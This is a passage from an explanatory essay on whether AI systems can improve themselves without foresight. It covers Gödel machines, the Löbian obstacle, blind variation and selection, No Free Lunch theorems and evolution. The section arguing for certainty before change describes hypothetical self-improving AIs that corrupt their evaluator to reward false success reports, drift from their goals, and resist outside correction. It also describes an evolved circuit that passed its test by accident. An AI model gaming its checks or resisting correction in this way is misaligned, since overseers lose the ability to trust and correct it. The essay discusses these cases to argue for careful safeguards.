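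An AI can also learn more from what it already has by computing for longer. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with a row of n boxes, one of which contains a 1 while all the others contain 0. The row as a whole fixes where the 1 is, but someone who has time to open only some of the boxes may not find out. With 1,024 boxes, the position of the 1 amounts to 10 bits of information. A searcher who opens half of them gains 5.5 bits on average:

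- Half the time the searcher finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits.
- Half the time the searcher finds only zeros, which halves the number of possible positions and so gives 1 bit.

Opening more boxes adds no information to the row, but the searcher learns more. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives a similar result for cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells by a fixed rule. One rule produced very little information and another produced what looked like random noise, but a third produced patterns whose structure an observer could learn. An observer with unlimited computing time would learn nothing from any of them, because it could work out every pattern from the starting row. Real AI systems have limited computing time, so they can learn from the results of their own calculations.

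The argument about closed systems also does not apply to an AI that observes the world. If the AI runs an experiment, the result may contain information that was nowhere in its code. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major technical figure in the field who claimed that problem-solving could go on independently of its environment.

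The closed-system argument does work against one kind of loop. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that generates text and a successor that learns only to reproduce that text. The best possible successor is an exact copy. In practice the copying is imperfect, but nothing in the loop makes one change better than another. In a simple model of the process, each generation that learns from N samples loses on average 1/N of the remaining diversity. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37% of the original diversity would be left after 1,000 generations.

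Outside information can correct the loop even if its share of the training data shrinks towards zero, as long as the shares from all generations add up without limit. Zenil and colleagues show this with a model that mixes some real data into each generation. If the share of real data is a half, then a third, then a quarter and so on, the total grows without limit and the model's original errors eventually disappear. If the share falls faster, to a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, the total stays finite and half of the original error remains.

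The correction also doesn't have to be data from people. The rules of chess, a proof checker or a clock that times a program can all show that a change is bad, however confident the AI is in it. So an AI could work without any human help and still not be a closed system. For this reason, Zenil and colleagues describe their thesis as narrower than a general proof of impossibility.

Their hardest case is close to the one that worries Deutsch. An AI that improves across many fields may also have to improve its evaluator. If the same model proposes the changes, sets the target and judges the results, its scores may rise only because it agrees with itself more and more.

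### How fast and how far a search can go

Without premise 3, the remaining questions are how quickly a search finds improvements and whether it eventually stops finding them. Hall separated these questions. He estimated that a human-level AI running a thousand times faster than a person could produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. But he pointed out that chimpanzees could not build even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they worked on it. Similarly, a system might run very fast and still be unable to find the changes it needs.

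Self-improving programs have often stopped improving early. Hall cites Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closer than other early programs to the kind of learning researchers wanted, but then stopped making progress. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most autonomous self-improvement loops still level off quickly.

One possible explanation comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, that machines that build other machines have a critical level of complexity. Below it the process degenerates, and above it each machine can produce others more complex than itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* suggests that language models may face a similar threshold, which depends on whether a system can form and use a sufficiently complete description of what it is trying to improve. A system below the threshold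 might still make partial improvements, or progress with outside help.

This hypothesis is hard to test because there is no single measure of a language model's complexity. A loop that levels off may also have run out of good candidates or reached the highest score its test allows. If so, a new source of candidates or a harder test might be enough to get it improving again.

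## Approving a change without predicting what it will lead to

People can have good grounds for approving a system without being able to predict what it will do or discover. This matters for planned improvement, which looks more demanding than search. A search can find improvements that nobody foresaw, because the evaluator picks them out after the search has produced them. An AI that designs its own successor has to judge the successor before handing over to it, even though the successor may be more intelligent.

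### Deep Blue's programmers

In 1997 IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves by their own judgment, because otherwise they could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the moves they predicted. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page in an online encyclopedia about AI safety, makes the general claim that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when a task is too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about a character of greatly amplified intelligence. The editor replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

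The principle has exceptions. Anyone who knows perfect play at noughts and crosses can predict a perfect opponent fairly well. A reader of the Arbital page also objected, correctly, that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through all its calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. The principle therefore makes most sense as a claim about what someone can predict in the time available.

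Deep Blue's programmers still had good reason to expect strong play, because they knew that the program searched possible continuations and chose moves that led to positions it rated highly. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, calls this a "well-justified but abstract belief" that Deep Blue was trying to win. The belief was far from certain, since an earlier version had lost a match to Kasparov in 1996.

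Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines the term as being less sure of a system's actions but more sure of their result. Its example is an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to the probabilities a spectator assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. In any position, the spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to win far more often. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably a good move that the spectator missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The spectator's confidence in Deep Blue therefore comes from knowing how it chooses its moves, which the move-by-move forecasts don't capture.

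An AI can reason about its successor in the same way. It might establish that the successor will choose the move its search rates highest in every position, without working out what any of those moves are. Yudkowsky points out that even deciding to think for another minute takes this kind of reasoning. A chess player who does so expects the extra thought to help but cannot predict what the thoughts will be.

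### The Gödel machine

The most demanding design for planned self-improvement requires a proof before every change. The computer scientist Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It has four main parts:

- The axioms are the statements that the machine takes as given. They describe how its hardware works, what its starting code is, what it knows about its environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability.
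- The utility function says what counts as success. A typical one is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
- The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove things about them from the axioms.
- The target theorem is the statement that the machine has to prove before it adopts a rewrite. It says that switching to the new code now gives higher utility than carrying on with the present code.

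The machine can contain a complete description of its own starting code, since a program can be written to print itself. This does not conflict with Popper's argument about self-prediction, because the machine can have its own code without knowing everything that code will later compute.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. It gives each program time in proportion to a probability set at the start, and it doubles the total time in each round. If a round allows 1,024 steps, for example, a program with a probability of one in eight gets 128 of them. The small programs can only add axioms or apply valid rules of inference, so none of them can produce an invalid proof.

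The machine starts without the rewrite it will eventually adopt or the proof for it, and has to search for both. So even this design doesn't require content foresight, though it does require the strictest kind of outcome foresight when it adopts a change.

The target theorem also requires the machine to show that switching now is better than waiting, because "carrying on" includes whatever better rewrites the present code might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine adopts is "globally optimal". This optimality is relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and proof search, and it assumes that the axioms are consistent. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, a rewrite that is optimal under them may be a bad one.

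### A sorting routine and a training method

Suppose that a Gödel machine has to sort many lists of 1,000 different numbers and earns more reward the sooner it finishes. Its present routine compares every pair of numbers, which takes 499,500 comparisons for each list. The proof searcher finds a routine called merge sort, which sorts the two halves of a list separately and then merges them. Merge sort needs fewer than 10,000 comparisons. To keep the example simple, suppose that the only alternative is to keep the old routine for good. The proof could then go as follows:

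1. For every possible list, merge sort gives the same output as the old routine.
2. It saves at least 489,500 comparisons on each list.
3. Installing it takes as long as a million comparisons, so the change pays for itself after three lists.
4. The machine has more than three lists left to sort, and finishing sooner earns more reward, so switching gives higher utility.

The first two steps hold for all lists, so the proof doesn't depend on which ones will arrive. It also only has to show which option has the higher utility, not calculate either utility exactly. Schmidhuber gives a similar example, in which the machine doubles the speed of part of its own proof searcher.

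Now suppose the candidate is a new method of training a language model, and utility depends on how good the trained model is at AI research. The axioms describe what the computer does at every step, so together with the training data they may determine what the trained model will be like. But nobody knows a general way to derive the model's abilities from the axioms that is much shorter than training the model and testing it. The benefit also depends on which research problems come up later, and the axioms don't list them.

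The machine could run a small test first. Schmidhuber lets it use observed results as facts in its proofs, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. The machine might even be able to prove that a test is worth running. But even if the new method does better on a small model, it may not do better on a large one.

Schmidhuber handles uncertainty by including the rules of probability among the axioms, so that the machine proves things about expected utility. Someone could add an axiom saying that a method which wins ten small tests has a 90% chance of winning at full size. The machine might then be able to prove that it should switch to that method. But the proof would depend on the 90% figure, which would have to come from experience. If the figure were wrong, the change could do harm even though the proof was valid. So for changes like this, requiring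 a proof still means trusting tests, because the axioms rely on them.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, even one that would work. Sometimes no proof exists, or the machine doesn't have time to find it. He expects limited changes to be easier to prove useful than complete rewrites. For example, if a machine's fridge is empty and the shops close in half an hour, it may be able to prove that it should leave now without first working out the best route.

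### The Löbian obstacle

A further difficulty arises when the successor will also approve changes by proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examined an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. An untrusted component suggests alternatives, and the agent accepts one only with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If the agent considers building a successor of the same kind, it would like to argue:

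1. The successor will either take the default action or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the default.

This argument respects Vinge's principle because it does not require predicting which action the successor will take. But its second step is a problem if both agents use the same logic, because the first agent then has to prove, within that logic, that everything the logic proves is true. Gödel showed that a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency. Martin Löb later showed that it can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The first agent could therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only where it had already reached them itself, which defeats the purpose of having a more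 intelligent successor. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

Halbach (2026) shows what goes wrong in a short derivation. Suppose a logic proves that all its own proofs can be trusted, and let G be the sentence "this logic does not prove G".

- If the logic proves G, then G is true, so the logic does not prove G. The logic can follow this reasoning, so it proves that it does not prove G.
- But that is exactly what G says, so the logic has now proved G.
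- The logic can also confirm that it has proved G. It therefore proves both that it proves G and that it doesn't, which is a contradiction.

A logic that contains a contradiction can prove anything, including that a disastrous change is an improvement.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the obstacle too. In the full version of the target theorem, the machine has to compare switching now with whatever the unchanged machine would do later. It cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. If the logic were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might later "prove" anything and by luck adopt the best possible program. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that switching now is strictly better. The argument applies even to the sorting example, since the proof above avoided the problem only by assuming that the alternative was to keep the old routine for good.

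Fallenstein and Soares use what they call the procrastination paradox to show why it is dangerous to let an agent simply trust its successor's logic. Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a button eventually. The agent reasons that if it doesn't press the button today, then tomorrow it will either press it or have found a proof that the button will get pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent concludes that it can wait. It reasons the same way every day and never presses the button. An agent that cannot trust its future proofs cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button now.

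### Partial remedies

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker logic. The designers start with ordinary mathematics and build seven stronger logics, each of which adds a rule that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent that uses the seventh can approve a successor that uses the sixth, and so on down to ordinary mathematics. After seven rewrites, there is no weaker logic left in the sequence for the next successor to use.

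Fallenstein also found an infinite sequence of logics in which each one can trust the next, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. However, this trust covers only statements that can be checked up to any given moment, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". The agent also has to move to a different logic at each step.

In another approach, model polymorphism, an agent proves that an action is safe for some unspecified number of further steps. Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, interviewed Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind whose team tried to implement this in a simple simulated world. The team built much of the software it needed and learned more about what a proof would require, but Kumar described proving a theorem about several steps of self-reflection as a massive undertaking.

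*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the second agent should only think, while the first keeps control of all actions. For a self-modifying machine, it notes, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle and proposed two that avoid it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) reported that the results on trusting a more intelligent future self covered only limited ways of making decisions, such as accepting any option that is good enough.

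Like Alexander's theorem, the obstacle still lets an agent rely on good evidence instead of proof, which is roughly how mathematicians come to trust ordinary mathematics. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a longer paper by Fallenstein and Soares, concedes that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. The two still expect related problems to arise without proofs, with some support from a system that used probabilities to avoid the obstacle but ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. This is a reason to be careful about how an AI comes to trust its successors.

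### The case for certainty before change

The Gödel machine has to prove beforehand that a change will help because its designer prohibited changes without proof. Other designs drop this rule. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, uses tests instead. The rule is very restrictive, since it excludes most of the changes that AI researchers actually make, but a serious argument for it is that an AI may be unable to detect or reverse some mistakes after making them.

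For example, suppose an AI scores each new version of itself on 500 programming problems, and a faulty change to the evaluator makes it accept any program that reports success. Versions that falsely report success will get the best scores. If a later version restores the old evaluator and goes back to solving the problems honestly, it will score worse on the faulty test, so the AI will reject the repair.

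Changes to goals raise the same problem. An AI meant to cure diseases might change its goal to publishing papers about diseases. It would then judge any proposal to change back by how many papers that would produce. A Gödel machine may change its utility function only if it can prove that the new one is better according to the old one. The proof has to come before the change, because afterward the machine no longer uses the old utility function.

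Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, add that people may not be able to correct the mistake from outside. A system that had become more intelligent than its programmers could acquire new hardware or create other agents, and most goals would give it a reason to resist changes to those goals. They also doubt that tests alone would reveal a problem in time. They cite an experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, but instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed the test, but presumably it would have stopped working without those computers nearby.

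Small risks also add up over many changes. If each change independently has a one in 1,000 chance of doing irreversible harm, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes safely is about 37%. If the risk per change is one in a million, the chance of getting through them safely is about 99.9%. Ordinary testing can rarely show that a risk is that low. For this reason, Soares and Fallenstein think an AI may need something like formal proof for its most dangerous changes. They compare this with autopilot software, which engineers often check with formal methods.

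This argument has two limits. First, a proof protects only what the designers wrote down. If the original utility function was wrong, a Gödel machine would preserve the error. Second, many changes are easy to reverse. An AI that keeps its old code and an independent copy of the old test can try a faster training method and go back if the results are bad. The case for certainty is therefore strongest for changes to the goals, the evaluator and the mechanisms for undoing other changes.

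An AI could also require proof that a change is safe without requiring proof that it is useful. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes systems in which a language model, a person or a search program proposes a change together with a proof, and a small trusted checker decides whether to admit it. In one example, the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and a change must not alter the results of existing programs. The checker admits a change that makes "2 3 4", which previously had no meaning, mean 2 × 3 × 4. It rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because 1 + 2 would then give 6.

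The proposer in such a system needs no foresight, since the checker will reject its bad suggestions. But this check works because the interpreter's old results were correct and worth keeping. A new training method is supposed to change a model's answers, so its designers would first have to specify which answers must stay the same.

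## Blind variation and selection

The psychologist Donald Campbell thought all new knowledge comes from a similar division between proposing and checking. *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960) describes a three-part process in which something produces varied candidates, a consistent test selects those that fit, and memory or copying preserves them so that later candidates can build on them. Campbell meant this to cover biological evolution, animals that learn by trial and error, and scientists working on a theory.

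He started from the same point as Popper but used it to explain how knowledge grows. He argued that people can't get beyond what they know just by applying it, so real gains must come from "explorations going beyond the limits of foresight or prescience" (quoted in Kronfeldner, 2009, *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*).

Campbell's claim is too strong if it means that every good fit comes from trying things out. Gary Cziko gives a counterexample in *Universal Selection Theory*. A locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and file it down where the lock has marked it, without trying a series of keys. Cziko thinks Campbell is right about knowledge that is new to everyone, whereas the locksmith only copies a shape that the lock already contains.

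### What "blind" means

Kronfeldner separates three things that people have meant by "blind":

- Variation is random if every candidate is equally likely.
- Variation is undirected if the causes that produce a candidate have nothing to do with whether it will be useful.
- Variation is unjustified if whoever produces a candidate doesn't know beforehand whether it is worth keeping.

In biology, variation is blind in the sense that a mutation does not become more likely because the organism would benefit from it. Mutations can still differ in likelihood, since some stretches of DNA mutate more often than others and ultraviolet light raises the rate. More generally, variation is blind if it is no more likely than chance to produce good candidates. A program that changes a training recipe's learning rate nine times out of ten and the order of the data once has a strong preference, but its variation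 is still blind if that preference doesn't make good recipes more likely. A program that works through the recipes in alphabetical order can also be blind.

Campbell later tried replacing "blind" with "unjustified", which covers much more. An expert's carefully considered hypothesis is unjustified in this sense because it might still be wrong. Yet it may be far more likely to succeed than a random guess, which makes it guided variation.

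### The dispute over creativity

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has defended Campbell's account for decades. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) he concedes that he did it some harm early on, by calling it Darwinian and treating "blind" as "random", neither of which Campbell had done. His current version gives each idea three numbers between 0 and 1:

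- *p* is how likely the idea is to occur to the person straight away.
- *u* is how useful the idea turns out to be.
- *v* is how much the person knew about its usefulness in advance.

The idea's creativity is then (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*), and the closer *v* is to zero, the blinder the idea is. An unusual and very useful idea that began as an informed hunch might have *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, which gives a creativity of about 0.41. If the person had been sure that it would work, as a mathematician is when solving a quadratic equation with the standard formula, *v* would be 1 and the idea's creativity would be zero.

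On this definition, a highly creative idea has to be blind, but only because Simonton includes surprise in creativity. He acknowledges that this can look like a tautology. Someone who thinks a sufficiently brilliant scientist could be creative while knowing that an idea will work can reject surprise as a factor.

Simonton also distinguishes searchers who know that one of their options is right from those who don't. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right. Each had about a one in four chance, but he had return foresight because he knew that trying all four would succeed. A palaeontologist who digs at a new site may have very little return foresight, because they don't know whether the site contains any fossils.

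Critics of Campbell's account argue that scientists' ideas are guided. Kronfeldner's main example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the atoms of a benzene molecule form a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him both think of this hypothesis and judge it. In biological evolution, by contrast, the conditions that determine which mutations survive do not make useful mutations more likely to occur.

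One defence of blind variation is that people unconsciously form many blind combinations, and the guided ideas they notice come from these. If so, a longer break from a problem should make a sudden insight more likely, because the mind has more time to combine things. Kronfeldner cites experiments by Seifert and colleagues in which the length of the break made no difference. Insight became more likely when people had got stuck and then happened to come across a relevant clue. These results don't support unconscious trial and error, but they don't rule it out.

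The two sides agree on most of the facts. Simonton accepts that expertise shapes which ideas occur to people, and Kronfeldner accepts that people usually don't know beforehand whether a new idea will work. Kronfeldner objects that once "blind" means only "might fail", hardly anyone would deny Campbell's claim. That seems right as a criticism of a theory of creativity. But the modest claim is enough to answer the puzzle about self-improvement, because it means even well-guided researchers depend on testing.

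Campbell's theory also doesn't need variation to be blind. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The trial-and-error method* points out that the success of evolutionary theory shows that blindness is sufficient, not that it is necessary. Knowledge can make the candidates better, and selection will still improve on them.

### Simon's safe

Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, used a safe to show how feedback can replace foresight. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, which makes 10^20 combinations. A burglar who tries them blindly needs about 5 × 10^19 tries on average, half the total. At one try a second, this would take about 1.6 trillion years.

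Now suppose the safe is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting. The burglar still starts out knowing nothing about the combination, but can now turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there and move on to the second. Each dial takes about 50 tries, so the whole lock takes about 500, or a little over eight minutes.

Without the click, this method fails, because the burglar has no reason to leave a dial at one setting rather than another. Turning each dial through all 100 settings and then back to where it began tries only 991 combinations, and the chance that one of them opens the safe is about one in 10^17.

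There are also cases in between, where the safe clicks only when a whole group of dials is right. If the dials are grouped in pairs, the burglar has to search five pairs with 10,000 settings each, which takes about 25,000 tries. If they are in groups of five, the search takes about 10 billion. So the number of tries a search takes depends heavily on how many things have to be right at once before the searcher learns anything.

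The burglar also has to be able to keep what the clicks reveal. Simon illustrates this with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when its maker puts it down to answer. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, and he goes out of business. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and joins those into larger units, so he loses only a few minutes' work at each call. If there is a one in 100 chance of an interruption with each part, Simon estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, though a fuller calculation gives about 2,000.

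Simon thought that human problem-solving was a mixture of trial and error and selectivity, and that the selectivity came from seeing how earlier attempts turned out and remembering what worked on similar problems. He warned that his example of opening a safe probably exaggerates how much time feedback saves in biological evolution, because in the example every combination is equally likely.

Some feedback shows which way to change something, as well as whether a change helped. People train neural networks by backpropagation, which calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's internal numbers would reduce the error. The changes are therefore far from blind, even though nobody can predict what the trained network will look like.

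Feedback can also lead a search to the wrong place. Cziko describes a drug for high blood pressure that works slightly at a low dose, hardly at all at a medium dose and best at a high dose. A doctor who starts low and makes small adjustments will settle on the low dose, because every small change makes the result worse. Backpropagation can get stuck in the same way. The searcher then has to try something far from the current best, and that jump is blind if nothing indicates where to look.

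### When no method beats chance

All search methods do equally badly on the silent safe. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved more generally that every search method, including picking candidates at random, does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. A method that does better than another on some problems must do worse on others.

For example, suppose there are three training recipes, A, B and C, and each is either good or bad. That makes eight possible problems, from all three bad to all three good. A researcher who tests only A finds a good recipe in four of the eight. A researcher who tests any two recipes finds at least one good one in six. Letting the first result decide the second test, for example by trying B if A is good and C if A is bad, also succeeds in six, because A's result carries no information about the others.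 Among the four problems in which A is bad, B is good in two and C is good in two.

*Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (2012) identifies two of the proof's assumptions as fundamental: there are finitely many candidates, and a search never tests the same one twice. The average also has to give every problem equal weight. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) stresses that the theorems do not imply that this weighting describes the world.

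In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, Igel and Toussaint (2004) state that all methods tie on a smaller collection of equally weighted problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the candidates always produces another problem in the collection. The silent safe meets this condition. Any combination might be the right one, so moving the success to a different combination gives another possible safe.

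The clicking safe does not meet this condition. A combination's score is the number of dials set correctly, so changing one dial of the correct combination always gives a score of nine. Shuffling the scores could give zero to combinations that differ from the correct one by a single dial, which cannot happen in a safe of this kind. Turning one dial at a time works because combinations that differ by one dial have similar scores.

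The condition is strict. In the example with three recipes, only 15 of the 255 possible collections of the eight problems meet it. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* extends the analysis to problems with unequal weights and concludes that one cannot expect the necessary conditions to hold.

So the theorem doesn't rule out an AI that is better at finding improvements than chance, or than people. It averages over all possible problems, and almost all of them are patternless. With 1,000 recipes, each good or bad, there are 2^1,000 possible problems. Fewer than one in 10^30 of them has enough pattern for a program of under 900 bits to describe it. Real problems are usually much more regular. For example, two almost identical recipes often produce almost equally good models.

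The theorem does rule out a search that works well on every problem. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready draw the practical lesson that a search must use knowledge of the particular problem to beat random search.

### Whether a good fit is foresight

If a search succeeds only when its method suits the problem, perhaps whoever chose the method had to foresee the solution.

The burglar's method depends on the safe clicking. But the method is the same for all 10^20 combinations, so knowing that it works can't amount to knowing the combination. That knowledge gives the burglar very strong return foresight, because the burglar can predict that about 500 tries will be enough. Other knowledge might give the burglar some outcome foresight as well. If the owner was born in 1962, a combination that contains 19 and 62 may be more likely to open the safe than one that doesn't, though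 the burglar would still have to try it.

Campbell answered Simon in a similar way. Simon had helped write Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems by following promising leads instead of trying everything. He took this to show that the trial and error was highly selective and not completely blind. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes Campbell's reply that the program's selectivity, where appropriate, was "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort". In Campbell's view, this wisdom explained why the program had fewer places to look, but not how it found a new proof among them.

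Campbell's answer understates the value of narrowing a search. If a rule of thumb cuts 10^20 candidates to 500, the rule is the main reason the right one can be found in a reasonable time. But he is right that the rule doesn't contain the solution, and that the remaining candidates still have to be searched.

A method can also suit a problem without anyone knowing that it does. Evolution works partly because an organism with a slightly altered copy of a healthy parent's DNA is much more likely to survive than one with random DNA, but nobody chose copying for that reason. The fit between a method and a problem becomes foresight only if someone knows about it and uses it to decide what to do.

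Such knowledge can come from earlier searches. Principia Cybernetica Web describes Campbell's idea of a vicarious selector, which is retained knowledge that rejects candidates before they are tested in the world. For example, if an AI finds that every recipe with a very high learning rate ruins the training run, it can remember this and discard such recipes without testing them. A search that begins blind may therefore become more guided over time. If an AI does this with what it learns about improving AI systems, each round of search can reduce the testing needed in the next, which is the kind of feedback that recursive self-improvement requires.

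The sceptic can still reasonably ask whether the knowledge will carry over to later problems, which the old methods may not suit. The AI could search for a better search method, but that search also works only if there is some regularity for it to exploit, and no theorem guarantees that the regularities will last.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

In *Proving Darwin* (2012), the mathematician Gregory Chaitin presents a model that shows, for one idealized case, how much a search loses by being blind if it can keep its gains. Each organism in the model is a computer program that calculates a single whole number and then stops. The larger the number, the fitter the organism. A fitter program is always possible, and no general method can find the fittest program of each length.

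A mutation is also a program, which takes the current organism as input and produces a new one. Coin tosses determine the mutation's bits, so each extra bit makes a mutation half as likely. The new organism replaces the old one if it calculates a larger number.

Chaitin compared how many mutations it takes to reach the largest number that any program of up to N bits can calculate. The powers of N below show how the number of mutations grows but omit constant factors, so the last column is only a rough guide.

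| Method | Mutations needed | If N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which starts afresh each time | about 2^N | about 10^30 |
| Cumulative random mutation, which builds on earlier successes | between N^2 and N^3 | between 10,000 and 1 million |
| Intelligent design, which makes the best choices in the best order | about N | about 100 |

Random mutation does so well because the designer's mutations are short. They differ mainly by a number between 1 and N, which takes few bits to write, so each turns up by chance about once in somewhat more than N tries. Waiting for N of them therefore takes somewhat more than N^2 tries. In this model, giving up foresight slows progress far less than giving up the ability to build on earlier gains.

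But Chaitin's model relies on an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will stop. The model uses it to skip mutations that run forever or produce organisms that do. Turing proved that no program can do what the oracle does, so a single step in the table may stand for more work than any computer could finish. A real search could give each program a time limit, but it would then throw away slow programs that might have calculated the largest numbers. The mutations are also much more powerful than changes to a few letters of DNA, since a single one can rewrite the whole organism. The result shows that search without foresight can be efficient in principle, but it doesn't estimate how long evolution or an AI would take.

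### Two attempts to evolve programs

The idea started badly on real computers. In *A Learning Machine* (1958), R. M. Friedberg of IBM described a system that tried to learn to program by changing its own instructions. Its programs had 64 instructions, and its tasks were as simple as copying one bit from one place to another. The only feedback after each run was whether the answer was right. The system scored individual instructions by how well the programs containing them had done, and used these scores to decide which instructions to replace.

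The computer scientist Marvin Minsky reported in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that the system learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but took about 1,000 times as long as pure chance would have.

Two features of the set-up help explain this. When a program succeeded, instructions that had contributed nothing could share the credit, so the scores were a poor guide to which instructions to keep. Most small changes to a program also either make no difference or ruin it, so the system rarely had partial progress to build on. The system was worse off than the burglar with the silent safe, because misleading feedback can keep returning a search to bad candidates, while the burglar can at least try each combination once.

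In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google had much more success with *AutoML-Zero*, which started from empty programs and evolved ones that could learn to classify small images. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from examples. The system repeatedly copied one of the more accurate programs and changed the copy at random, for example by adding or removing an instruction. The instructions were basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a vector by a matrix.

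The search found simple linear models first, then small neural networks that learned by backpropagation. Later it found refinements that people also use, such as averaging the network's weights during training. When examples were scarce, it evolved programs that added noise while learning, similar to a standard technique for keeping a network from memorising its data. Nobody had given the system any of these methods, and its mutations were not directed towards them.

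Accuracy gave this search a measure of partial progress, which Friedberg's lacked. A program that classifies 60% of the images correctly scores higher than one that classifies 55%, even if both are far from good. This isn't a controlled comparison, though, because the Google system also had vastly more computing power and a different kind of task.

The researchers' own knowledge helped too. They divided the programs into three suitable parts and chose operations useful for machine learning. They also knew that the search space contained good methods, because people had already found some. Someone looking for an unknown method would not have this return foresight. *AutoML-Zero* was not recursive self-improvement, because it did not use the learning methods it found to improve its own search.

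### Evolution as a proof of possibility

Biological evolution is a far larger example, and it started without a programmer. Undirected mutations and selection produced human brains, which Kruel takes for granted even in a sceptical comparison of intelligence with evolution. So intelligence can arise without anyone foreseeing how it will work. This doesn't establish that we have the resources to repeat the process.

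One estimate in Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report on when AI might transform the world, adds up the computation that nervous systems did during evolution, from the first animals with neurons to modern humans. Cotra assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, most of them as simple as tiny worms, and that each did about 10,000 operations a second on average. Over about a billion years, that is roughly 10^41 operations. A computer that does 10^18 operations a second would need about three million billion years to do that many.

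Other assumptions give larger totals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered simulating 10^25 neurons for a billion years. Even with a very simple model of each neuron, needing only 1,000 operations a second, this would take about 3 × 10^44 operations. Neither figure includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, which could be large.

These totals may still be far more than an engineer would need. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and most of the computation took place in animals under little pressure to become more intelligent. As Turing hoped, an experimenter could go faster, for example by testing directly for intelligence, starting each generation as soon as the last one finished its tests, and dropping whole lineages that were not improving.

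But the totals may also be too low. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss an observer-selection effect. Suppose that evolution produces intelligent life on only one in a billion suitable planets. The inhabitants of that planet would see that evolution had succeeded there, just as they would if it succeeded everywhere. Its success on Earth is therefore poor evidence that it usually succeeds. If it needed a billion planets, a fair estimate would be about 10^50 operations instead of 10^41.

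Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence less distorted by the selection effect. Octopuses and crows are good at solving problems, and their ancestors separated from ours long before any of these lineages had large brains. People could have existed to ask the question even if octopuses and crows had turned out stupid. Their intelligence therefore suggests that evolution can produce this much ability fairly readily once simple nervous systems exist. It doesn't show that the earlier steps were easy, since all these animals share them. Nor does it show that the last steps to human intelligence were easy.

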